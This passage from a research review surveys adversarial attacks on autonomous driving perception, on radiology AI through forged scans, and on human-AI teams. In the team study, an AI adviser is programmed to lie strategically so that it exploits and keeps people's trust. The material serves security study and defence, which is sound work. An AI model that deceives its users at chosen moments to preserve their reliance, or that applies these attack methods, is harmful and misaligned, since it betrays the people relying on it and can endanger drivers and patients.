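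An attacker's best move in one driving state can depend on how easily the car can be manipulated in the next. Suppose an attacker can make the car slow down 90% of the time, but can turn slowing into a full stop only 20% of the time. Getting the car to start parking works 50% of the time, and the attacker can then make it stop 80% of the time. With one try at each step, and ignoring stops the car would make anyway, slowing the car first leads to a stop 18% of the time, compared with 40% for parking first. The outcome also depends on how the car is tuned, since a fake obstacle may stop a cautious car, but a car tuned to keep moving will drive around it.

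This work is unfinished and includes no tests on real machines. It assumes that the attacker knows all the states and the success rate in each, which would be hard to learn about a commercial car. It also assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing, when in practice one might cause some third action. Choi and colleagues leave for later the defender's problem of how to rearrange the states so that attacks are less useful.

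### Commercial cars that remember signs

Much of the team behind the stop-sign simulations later tried the same three hiding attacks on real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands in the United States. One recognised stop signs, two recognised 25 mph signs, and one recognised both. The researchers could not see inside the commercial systems, so they designed patterns to fool two public detectors and then tried them on the cars, a method known as a transfer attack. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

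The attacks failed in all three attempts for 28 of the 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign. The other two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the 52% average the attacks' inventors had reported for transfer attacks.

One possible reason is that the cars store signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign every time, apparently until they passed its location. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, whereas an appearing attack only has to work once.

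Suppose there are m such moments during the approach, and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability x. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%, although both fool the model half the time at any one moment. Wang and colleagues let x vary with distance and recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks for an attacker who knows the detector. The rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. These estimates are probably too low because the moments aren't independent, and light or a viewing angle that helps the attack at one moment will usually help at the next.

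The tests on cars do not show that the attacks failed because cars memorise signs. The one car that did not memorise signs resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled did memorise stop signs. A simpler explanation is that patterns built for research models often don't transfer to commercial ones. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to memorise a sign. According to the researchers' formula, hiding attacks should work better at normal speeds.

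Newer tests give some support to the prediction that fake signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to make posters that detectors read as a particular sign but most people don't. Two production cars displayed the fake sign on 97% of passes. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such an image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. One defence cut the attack's success rate against a detector to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs.

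The same paper shows that an appearing attack also has to work early enough to affect the car's decision. In simulation, the new posters made a car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did, because the detector recognised their signs only at short range.

In both sets of tests on real cars, an attack counted as successful if a symbol on a display was missing or false. Neither set measured whether the car or its driver then did anything dangerous.

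### Driving systems that use language models

Some newer systems replace much of this pipeline with a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and describes what the car should do. Researchers still often test these models in isolation. *PhysPatch* (2025), for example, added adversarial patches to road scenes and asked models a multiple-choice question about whether to brake, accelerate, turn or go straight. Wrong answers are a bad sign, but the models were not controlling a car.

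Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested patches in a driving simulator, placing them on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. Three driving models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 74% to 76% of frames. Without a patch, they made inappropriate recommendations in 4% to 6%. The failures lasted for six to eight consecutive frames, sampled every half second, so waiting for several frames to agree would help less than it does in the stop-sign example. The study counted recommendations and did not report a crash rate. One model still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of the attacked frames, but often recommended driving on anyway. In the older pipeline, the planner would normally brake for a pedestrian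 the tracker had accepted.

*AD²* (2026) tested attacks in a simulation where cars acted on their mistakes, which its conclusion describes as still rare in research on such attacks. The cars used models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions, and the attacks interfered with the camera's signal rather than with signs. Disturbing only some of the frames made the driving significantly worse, so some cars may tolerate intermittent errors less well than a car with a good tracker does.

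Another approach is to have the model write out its reasoning, which might help people spot mistakes. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family by corrupting only their text instructions, not the images. The corruptions were odd capitals, scrambled words and misspellings, chosen at random at each step. In simulated drives based on 50 recorded clips, the corrupted text pushed the car well off its expected path in up to 72% of cases and made collisions more frequent. The written reasoning and the path often changed independently, so a passenger who reads that the car plans to slow down can't count on it doing so. Simple rules for filtering the text removed much of the problem. An attacker would also need a way to corrupt the text, which is harder than putting a sticker on a sign.

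### Drivers as a safeguard

A hiding attack leaves the sign readable to people, so an attentive driver can brake. It is much less clear whether a driver who has handed control of speed and steering to the car would notice in time that it isn't going to stop.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. At 30 mph, the car travels about 34 metres in that time and needs another 15 to stop, so the driver has to notice the problem almost 50 metres before the stop line. A car braking gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, would normally start to slow only about 26 metres before the line. A driver who waits until then to see whether the car slows will cross the line before braking.

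Chen and colleagues simulated drivers and other safeguards in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with more than 10,000 users. Their attacks involved patches on the road or on the vehicle ahead rather than signs. The simulation gave OpenPilot a false distance to that vehicle, a false steering path, or both. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident, although 12 of 120 runs without an attack did too. A simulated driver with the average reaction time prevented 40% of the accidents from false distances, 48% of those from false paths and 69% of those from the combined attack. For false paths, the driver prevented 78% of accidents with a one-second reaction time and 40% with 3.5 seconds.

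Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident caused by false distances when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it relied on the same misled camera model. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding a check that limits braking and acceleration lowered that to 38%, and adding emergency braking as well raised it only to about 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to emergency braking, which overrides the driver, but based on their figures, the check appears to have been a bigger problem.

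These results probably understate the risk of missed stop signs. The simulated driver always reacts to warnings or visible trouble, such as a vehicle too close ahead. But missing a stop sign on an empty road triggers no warning, and emergency braking based on the distance to the next vehicle would not activate because there is no vehicle ahead.

Most experiments with real drivers concern a different situation, in which the car prompts the driver to take over. The 41 people in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) received prompts to take over on a touchscreen, and the drivers in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) were also instructed to take control.

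Two older studies did ask people about attacks. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) showed participants images of a road with a patch designed to mislead a lane-centring system and asked whether they would take over driving. The subtler patches looked as innocent to them as ordinary road patches. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 30 people sat in a parked car. When they saw an image of a physical patch from earlier research, 80% chose to take over, but they could barely see subtler changes to the camera image. People answering questions about a picture are probably more alert than drivers whose cars have handled the last hundred stop signs correctly.

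None of these studies included the most relevant experiment, in which the automation stops correctly at several signs and then misses one without warning. Without that experiment, any estimate of how often drivers would prevent the violation is mostly guesswork.

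## Radiologists reading manipulated scans with AI assistance

A radiologist and any AI model that helps with the diagnosis usually work from the same digital scan, so someone who alters the file may mislead both. Unlike a driver, who can still see a stop sign that the car has misread, the radiologist has no direct view of what the scan is meant to show.

Depending on what the attacker changes, a manipulated scan can mislead only the model or both the model and the radiologist. A slight change to the pixels can alter the model's answer while the scan looks the same to a person, so a careful radiologist can still find the tumour. But an attacker can also erase the tumour, or add one that the patient doesn't have. The model and the radiologist then both interpret the altered scan reasonably but reach a false conclusion about the patient.

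Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, aimed for manipulations that people wouldn't notice. They had an image generator redraw each X-ray, and used access to the diagnostic model's internals to adjust the generator's instructions until the new image misled the model. They scored models by the chance of rating a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a test covering many diseases, three models scored 0.78 to 0.83 on the original X-rays and 0.44 to 0.49 on the redrawn ones. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 74% of these images, and for 96% in a simpler test with one lung condition. About a quarter of the images in the many-disease test had therefore changed enough to affect a person too, so the boundary between visible and invisible manipulation isn't sharp.

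### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used mammograms from 1,284 women to train a model to diagnose breast cancer and two generators to alter the images. One generator inserted cancerous-looking tissue into healthy mammograms, and the other removed cancerous tissue from real cases. Both were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both.

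The alterations changed the model's diagnosis in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right, or 69%. Removing signs of cancer changed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them did so in 209 of 319. The high rate for removals may partly reflect the model's tendency to diagnose "no cancer", because it had already missed 30 of the 74 real cancers in the test.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. For training, they studied 100 real images, each beside its altered version and a picture of the difference. They then judged 440 new images.

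| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered images recognised, before training | After training | Real images accepted as real, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The percentage of altered images recognised can mislead on its own. Radiologist 5 recognised 44% of them before training but also did not accept 39% of the real ones, which is little better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no downside, but the table supports this only for Radiologist 3. Radiologist 2 caught more fakes by becoming more suspicious of all images, Radiologist 1 doubted more real images without catching more fakes, and Radiologist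 4 barely changed. On average, recognition of altered images rose from 46% to 49%, while acceptance of real ones fell from 83% to 78%.

The radiologists did not make a diagnosis or see the model's answer. They also worked from shrunken images, without the patient's history or earlier mammograms. In clinical practice they would have more information, but they would not be looking for fakes.

### Lung scans and an unguarded network

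In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the more realistic situation, in which radiologists diagnose scans without suspecting tampering. CT scans are hard to edit by hand because they are three-dimensional. The attack software picks a location in the lungs, cuts out a small cube, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back. The researchers trained two GANs, one on nodules of at least 10 mm, which may be cancerous, and the other on tiny benign ones. Each took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

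Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans whose tumours the software had removed. On the unaltered scans they made one mistake in 60 readings. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to a screening model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition. It reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose scans had tumours removed. They describe the model as completely fooled, although it still reported cancer in the other four.

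The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The attack still succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removals, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 60% and 87%. The radiologists assessed 30 removal sites between them, recognised only two, and reported removals at five places that nobody had touched. With so few scans, the exact rates are unreliable, but the warning clearly did not stop the attack from working.

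A cruder forgery failed. When the researchers pasted saved tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified every fake but also rejected three of ten real cancers. The pasted tumours did not fit the surrounding anatomy, leaving cut airways and mismatched noise.

An attacker also has to reach the scans. With the hospital's permission, the team waited one night until cleaners opened the doors of a radiology department, then connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. Installing it took 30 seconds. The computer intercepted a test scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital had sent without effective encryption. The demonstration covered one hospital in 2019, but the attack required no unusual skill or equipment.

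### Is the radiologist an independent check?

Hospitals often justify imperfect AI by pointing out that a radiologist also reads the scan. If the model and the radiologist each miss 10% of cancers, and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, though,

P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(radiologist wrong, given that the model is wrong)

and false evidence makes the last term much larger than the radiologist's usual error rate. Suppose that an attacker has altered 1% of scans, and that the model and the radiologist are each wrong on 95% of those. Even if their errors are independent within each group of scans, the share on which both are wrong is

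0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9%

Nearly half of the errors that get past both readers now come from 1% of scans. Multiplying the two readers' overall error rates, each about 10.9%, would give a joint error rate of only 1.2%.

The published results of the lung-scan experiment do not show which mistakes the radiologists and the model shared, but the error rates were so high that they must have been wrong together on at least 77% of removals and 99% of additions. A second radiologist would probably not have helped much either, since the three radiologists and the model agreed closely.

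The mammogram study can't give a joint figure for the radiologists and the model, because the radiologists did not look specifically at the images that fooled the model, which were probably more convincing.

A check is independent only if it uses information the attacker hasn't altered, such as a biopsy or a new scan on another machine. This makes added tumours easier to correct than removed ones. A biopsy can show that a tumour is not there, though only after the patient has had a frightening diagnosis and an invasive procedure. A patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan may be sent home without further tests. An attacker also doesn't always need the false diagnosis to last. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a political candidate who withdraws after being told they have cancer.

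### When the radiologist sees the model's answer

An invisible change to a scan still leaves the radiologist with good evidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts may catch such attacks easily, because the model's wrong answer doesn't match what the image shows. This assumes that the wrong answer doesn't influence what the expert sees. The mammogram and lung-scan studies don't show whether it does, because they tested people and models separately. In other experiments, radiologists saw genuine images with wrong AI answers, the same situation an invisible attack would create.

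In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of them wrong. For the four cancers that the results wrongly marked as normal, the radiologists missed the cancer in 2.7% of readings without AI and 33% with it. For the eight healthy patients wrongly marked as abnormal, they recommended unnecessary follow-up in 51% of readings without AI and 86% with it.

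Small changes in presentation seemed to help. Missed cancers fell to 21% when the program drew a box around the areas it found suspicious, perhaps because this left radiologists more time for the other images. Unnecessary follow-up fell slightly, to 81%, when radiologists believed the hospital would not keep the AI's answer on file. The evidence is weak because the study analysed only five radiologists and four missed cancers, and the session with boxes always came last.

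The figures suggest that radiologists stop most invisible attacks but would do better without the compromised model. They missed a third of the cancers when the AI was wrong, whereas radiologists in the lung-scan study missed cancer in 90% of patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is large.

Experience appears to help readers resist bad AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool for finding bulges in the brain's arteries, using real false alarms it had produced. The least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 such spots as certainly normal without the tool, but only seven with it. The most experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial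 Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced radiologists too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In all these studies the wrong answers were fixed in advance or came from ordinary mistakes, so they don't measure reliance on an AI that gives wrong answers strategically.

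Removing the AI would have its own drawbacks. In the aneurysm study, readers found 97% of real aneurysms with the tool and 88% without it, and they worked about a quarter faster with it. But an attacker could exploit how readers responded to the tool. Many trusted that it rarely missed anything, and two said they would feel compelled to follow up its findings for legal reasons even when they doubted them.

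The order in which the radiologist and the AI assess a scan also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in screening: replacing one of two radiologists, sorting patients by risk before anyone reads the images, or advising a radiologist during the reading. A radiologist who decides before seeing the AI's answer would still give an independent opinion on a scan altered in ways people cannot see. Sorting patients first could make such changes more dangerous, because the AI's wrong answer might determine how carefully anyone looks at the scan. Neither arrangement helps much if an attacker has removed the tumour from the image.

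### Forgeries from general-purpose AI

The lung-scan attack needed a specially trained generator. By 2026, commercial image generators could produce convincing X-rays from a written request. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes text-guided editors that add or remove signs of disease in real scans.

Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists from six countries a mixture of real X-rays and fakes made with ChatGPT. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed fakes without prompting, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Once they knew about the fakes, their average accuracy was 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85%. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, did best but still missed some.

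Radiologists with more years of experience were no better at spotting the fakes. This fits the mammogram study, where the best of the five radiologists was the second least experienced. Knowing what a disease looks like may be little help in spotting a realistic forgery of it. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake X-rays, so they usually diagnosed what a fake was made to show.

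These fakes were entirely synthetic. An attacker who edits a real scan keeps most of the genuine anatomy. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google and found that such forgeries are harder to spot. Four radiologists recognised 56% of the fake X-rays generated from text alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real, healthy X-ray. They also labelled 7.6% of real X-rays as fake.

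That false alarm rate would make visual inspection unworkable as a routine check. If a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and ten are forged in this way, radiologists with these rates would catch three or four forgeries and raise about 7,600 false alarms. Staff would soon stop investigating the alarms. Radiologists would probably also be less suspicious in routine work than in the study, where 80% of the images were fake.

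When Wang and colleagues placed each missed forgery beside a real X-ray of the same disease and told the radiologists that one of the two was fake, they identified the fake about 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A patient's own earlier scans might offer a similar comparison, but the study did not test that.

The newer studies update the earlier results on how easily people recognise forgeries, and they show that making one now takes much less skill. None of them had unsuspecting radiologists diagnose tampered three-dimensional scans, so they do not replace the lung-scan experiment. They also did not test the situation that matters most for a hospital using AI, where a radiologist reads a forged scan alongside the wrong output it caused the model to give. Seeing the same false diagnosis from the model would presumably make the radiologist more confident in it.

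### Tamper detection and signed scans

Software may spot forgeries better than people do. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), a detector tested on images from 12 generators outperformed human experts. However, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues say in *HexMIL* (2026) that existing detectors do poorly on forgeries from generators they weren't trained on. Their own detector is meant to fix this, and it also marks the suspicious part of a CT scan.

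To detect invisible changes, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes disturbing each image slightly and checking how much the model's prediction changes. It reports very high detection rates and says that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method. That claim deserves suspicion, because many defences have failed once someone seriously tried to beat them. The method also seems poorly suited to detecting false evidence, such as a tumour added to a scan, because the image really does show a tumour and the model's prediction may be quite stable.

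A digital signature can reveal tampering without anyone having to judge the picture. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing a single pixel makes the check fail, so signatures work equally well against invisible changes and perfect forgeries. They would have exposed any tampering by the computer hidden in the hospital, which intercepted scans after they left the scanner's workstation.

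The standard file format for medical scans already supports digital signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital network using them. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not even encrypt scans on their internal networks, because encryption there was not common practice. Some older equipment could not encrypt scans at all. Seven years later, Tordjman's team and Wang and colleagues were still recommending signatures.

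Signatures also leave some tampering undetected. Malware on the scanner's workstation could alter a scan before it is signed, and malware in the viewing software could alter the image after the signature is checked. A more ordinary problem is that hospitals receive unsigned scans from old machines and outside clinics. If staff routinely accept these, an attacker can alter a signed scan and delete its signature.

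## Teams advised by a hostile AI

In the radiology experiments, researchers fixed the AI's wrong answers in advance. An attacker who controls an AI adviser over many decisions can instead let it give good advice until people rely on it, and then mislead them. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three with an AI adviser. For the first ten rounds, the adviser was right 75% of the time. For the last fifteen, a program decided in each round whether the adviser would answer correctly, with the aim of harming the team. The players did not know this.

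### How the game turned trust into points

In each round, the players chose a difficulty level and answered a question individually. They then saw the AI's answer and discussed the question in a chat. Finally, each player divided a fixed amount of influence among the three players and the AI, and the game revealed the correct answer and the team's score.

The *influence matrix* A records these choices. It has a row for each player and a column for each of the four possible recipients, and every row adds up to 1. A list p holds a 1 for each recipient who answered correctly and a 0 for each who didn't. The score is

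Score = 1ᵀAp

Ap gives the share of influence that each player placed on correct answers. Multiplying by 1ᵀ, a row of three ones, adds up the shares, so a perfect score is 3.

Suppose each of three players gives the AI a weight of 0.4 and each human 0.2, and that two players are right while the AI and the third player are wrong. Each player has then placed 0.4 on correct answers, so the team scores 1.2. If we remove the AI and rescale the weights, each human gets a third, each player has two thirds on correct answers, and the team scores 2.0, which is 0.8 more than with the AI. If the AI had answered correctly, the team would have scored 2.4.

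The gap between 2.4 and 1.2 is three times 0.4, the influence each player gave the AI. With the same weights, the gap would be 1.2 however many players were right. A wrong answer therefore does the most damage when the players rely most on the AI, but it also makes them rely on the AI less afterwards.

### Choosing when to lie

To handle this trade-off, the attacking program needed to predict how the players would react to each mistake. Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of this. The first, which they call the cognitive model, adapts earlier research on how one person's trust in a machine changes:

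t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here t is a player's trust in the AI, n_s and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers the player has seen from it, and w_s and w_f are how strongly that player reacts to each. The beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1, and its average in this case is

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f)

For example, if an adviser has been right eight times and wrong twice, and a player counts a failure three times as much as a success, the player's average trust in the adviser is 9/16, or 0.56. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/19, or 0.47, and it then takes four right answers to bring it back. The model calculates trust in the human teammates the same way, with separate sensitivities, and rescales the results so that each player's trust adds up to 1. It ignores the order of events, so in round 20 a mistake from round 2 counts as much as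 one from round 19.

The second model was a small neural network trained on an initial set of games. Its inputs were the round number, who was right in the current round, and everyone's record over the previous five rounds, and it predicted the whole influence matrix. It was clearly the better predictor. The cognitive model predicted the matrix less accurately than assuming that everyone receives equal influence, although it was slightly better than that assumption at predicting scores. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, also called *Learning to Lie*, describes the cognitive model more favourably, saying that it "does not lag too far behind".

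With either model, the attacker treated the game as a Markov decision process, the framework that Choi and colleagues used for attacks on cars. In each round it compared the expected damage from giving a right answer and a wrong one, including the effect on later rounds. The cognitive version planned to the end of the game, while the network version planned only five rounds ahead because going further took too much computing. To simplify the planning, Musaffar and colleagues assumed that the adviser would be right when all three players were right and wrong when all three were wrong, so the attacker mainly had to choose when the players disagreed.

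When the program deliberately gave wrong advice, it backed the answer of the player with the best record so far, if that answer was wrong. The team then saw its strongest member and its AI agree.

### The effect on the teams

Both attacks pushed scores below the level that the first ten rounds predicted. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams facing the network-based attacker (p < 0.01; here p is the probability of a drop at least this large if the attack had no effect), but not for the 12 teams facing the cognitive version (p = 0.12). The network-based attack also did significantly more damage than the cognitive one (p < 0.05). With only 12 teams, the non-significant result is weak evidence that the cognitive attack was harmless.

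The players learned to distrust the AI. Under the network-based attack, they gave its answers steadily less influence, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent significant harm. The players didn't learn to give more influence to their best teammate or less to their worst. One suggested explanation is that the AI damaged the best player's reputation by agreeing with that player's mistakes. Another is that the players were too similar in ability to tell apart after so few rounds.

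The players had good reason to trust the AI at first, so these losses should not be put down to gullibility. Judging from a table covering 15 teams' worth of rounds, the players were right about 42% of the time in the first ten rounds, compared with 75% for the AI. A team that gave the AI all its influence would have averaged 2.25 points a round, while one that divided its influence equally among the humans would have averaged less than 1.3. In one chat log from round 4, a player drops Berkshire for Hertfordshire "only because AI" had chosen it. This was reasonable, because the AI had been right in all three earlier rounds. We can learn less from the experiment about teams whose members know more than their adviser.

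### What the comparison can't separate

The study compares each team's scores before and during the attack. No team kept the honest adviser for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or harder questions could have lowered the scores. This looks unlikely, because hard questions made up 47% of those chosen before the attack and 49% during it, and the players' own accuracy rose slightly, to about 45%.

A bigger problem is that the attack changed two things at once. The adviser became less accurate, and it also chose its mistakes strategically. If each player gives the AI 0.4 and its accuracy falls from 75% to, say, 40%, the team loses

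3 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.42 points per round

even if the mistakes are random. To find out what the strategy added, the researchers would have needed a group whose adviser was wrong equally often but at random. They describe no such group. The difference between the two attackers is suggestive, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because the two may have lied at different rates. The study therefore shows that a bad adviser can harm a team that has learned to rely on it, and leaves open how much a clever one adds.

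Players got immediate feedback and saw every mistake within minutes. A doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, and people would presumably be slower to lose trust in the AI with such a delay. But the attacker also relied on immediate feedback to track everyone's record, and it had to know the correct answer in advance. Someone who has compromised a hospital's diagnostic model often won't know which patients have cancer. Musaffar and colleagues think these limits make their attack largely ineffective in the real world.

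The attack was probably weaker than it could have been. The players gave the AI more influence on harder questions, but neither model of trust included difficulty. An attacker that gave wrong answers only on hard questions might have done more damage and lost less trust.

### Language models in the players' place

The researchers also replayed the recorded games to four language models to see whether they would distribute influence better than the players had. They hid the questions because the models probably knew the answers. Each model saw who had been right in earlier rounds, what everyone had answered in the current round, and the players' chat. It then divided 100 points among the three humans and the AI. The replay is a fair test because the attacker's decisions depended only on who was right, so the models' choices would not have changed them.

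Over the whole game, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly below the human teams, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly above them. The attack significantly lowered the scores of all four models, even though their instructions, unlike the human players', warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

The scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, fell the most. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as the reasoning proceeds. They also offer a simpler explanation, that these models had done best before the attack. A model that quickly identifies the AI as the team's most accurate member will rely on it heavily, so its score can fall further when the AI turns hostile. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones might detect the change sooner.

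The models scored noticeably higher when given the chat logs, but giving them the full history instead of the last three rounds made little difference. People's comments about an answer evidently contain information that their record doesn't, such as whether they are guessing.

### Attacks that aim to destroy trust

Another kind of attacker wants people to stop using an AI that works. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested such an attack on 225 people recruited online. The participants sorted photographs of birds into nine categories with the help of an image model that was 96% accurate. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer.

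The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs with projected gradient descent so that the model got them wrong. For some participants, they chose the five at random. For others, they chose five that people were likely to feel sure about, based on how much 179 earlier volunteers had agreed with one another. The last ten photographs were unaltered and the same for everyone, and the model got all ten right.

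On these ten photographs, participants who had seen the model fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). The model was always right at this stage, so the earlier attacks were lowering participants' accuracy on photographs that had not been attacked. The effect was small, and timing explained only about 2% of the variation between participants. The difference in how much they said they trusted the model fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and there was no significant difference in how often they switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. How absurd the model's mistakes were made no clear difference, perhaps because birds that the model treats as very different may not look so different to a person.

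All the participants experienced five attacks, so the study shows the effect of choosing which photographs to attack, not the effect of being attacked. Lu and colleagues then designed an algorithm that estimates a person's trust and decides when to attack. In tests on datasets of human behaviour, it beat simpler strategies.

The trivia attacker followed nearly the opposite rule. To keep the team's trust, it avoided being wrong when all three players were right. An attacker who wants to discredit an AI should seek out those cases. A security team therefore can't assume that an attacker will try to hide, since a burst of obvious mistakes may be the whole attack.

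### Spacing the attacks

Fan and colleagues, whose count of papers showed how rarely this field studies human factors, explored timing in a simulation without any participants. A simulated person faces ten tasks with an AI's help. The person's reliance on the AI is a number that changes after each task:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × rating of the AI's last answer

If reliance is at or above a threshold, the person accepts the AI's answer. Otherwise the person decides alone, and the attack has no effect.

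In these simulations, two attacks did more harm than any other number. With more than two, the harm levelled off or declined because the simulated person had stopped listening to the AI. Two attacks worked best when one came at the start and the other at the end, and worst when they came consecutively.

The reasoning behind this is easiest to follow with numbers. In the simulation the person is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20% of the time. Assume that a successful attack always causes an error, and that a single attack makes the person stop relying on the AI for a while. Attacking the first two tasks then gives one certain error followed by nine decisions that the person makes alone:

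(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19

Attacking the last two tasks gives eight decisions that follow the AI, one successful attack, and one that fails:

(8 × 0.2 + 1 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.27

Now suppose the attacker strikes on the first and last tasks, and the person makes three decisions alone before relying on the AI again for the next five:

(2 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.33

With no attack, the person would follow the AI throughout and be wrong 20% of the time. The clumsiest of the three attacks leaves the person slightly better off, because it makes them lose trust in an AI that is less accurate than they are. If we swap the error rates of the person and the AI, the same attack raises errors from 10% to 28%. Whether lost trust protects or harms a team depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and the AI was more accurate in both the trivia game and the bird experiment.

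The simulated result seems fragile. Fan and colleagues state a starting reliance of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7, α = 0.8, and ratings of 0.3 for an attacked answer and 0.7 for an ordinary one in their comparison of two-attack strategies. An attack on the first task lowers reliance to exactly 0.70, which still just counts as trust. An attack on any later task lowers it below the threshold, and ordinary answers can never bring it back to 0.7. Two attacks can therefore both succeed only if one of them is on the first task, and a third can't succeed at all. The argument describes a person who loses trust and regains it, which doesn't really happen in this comparison.

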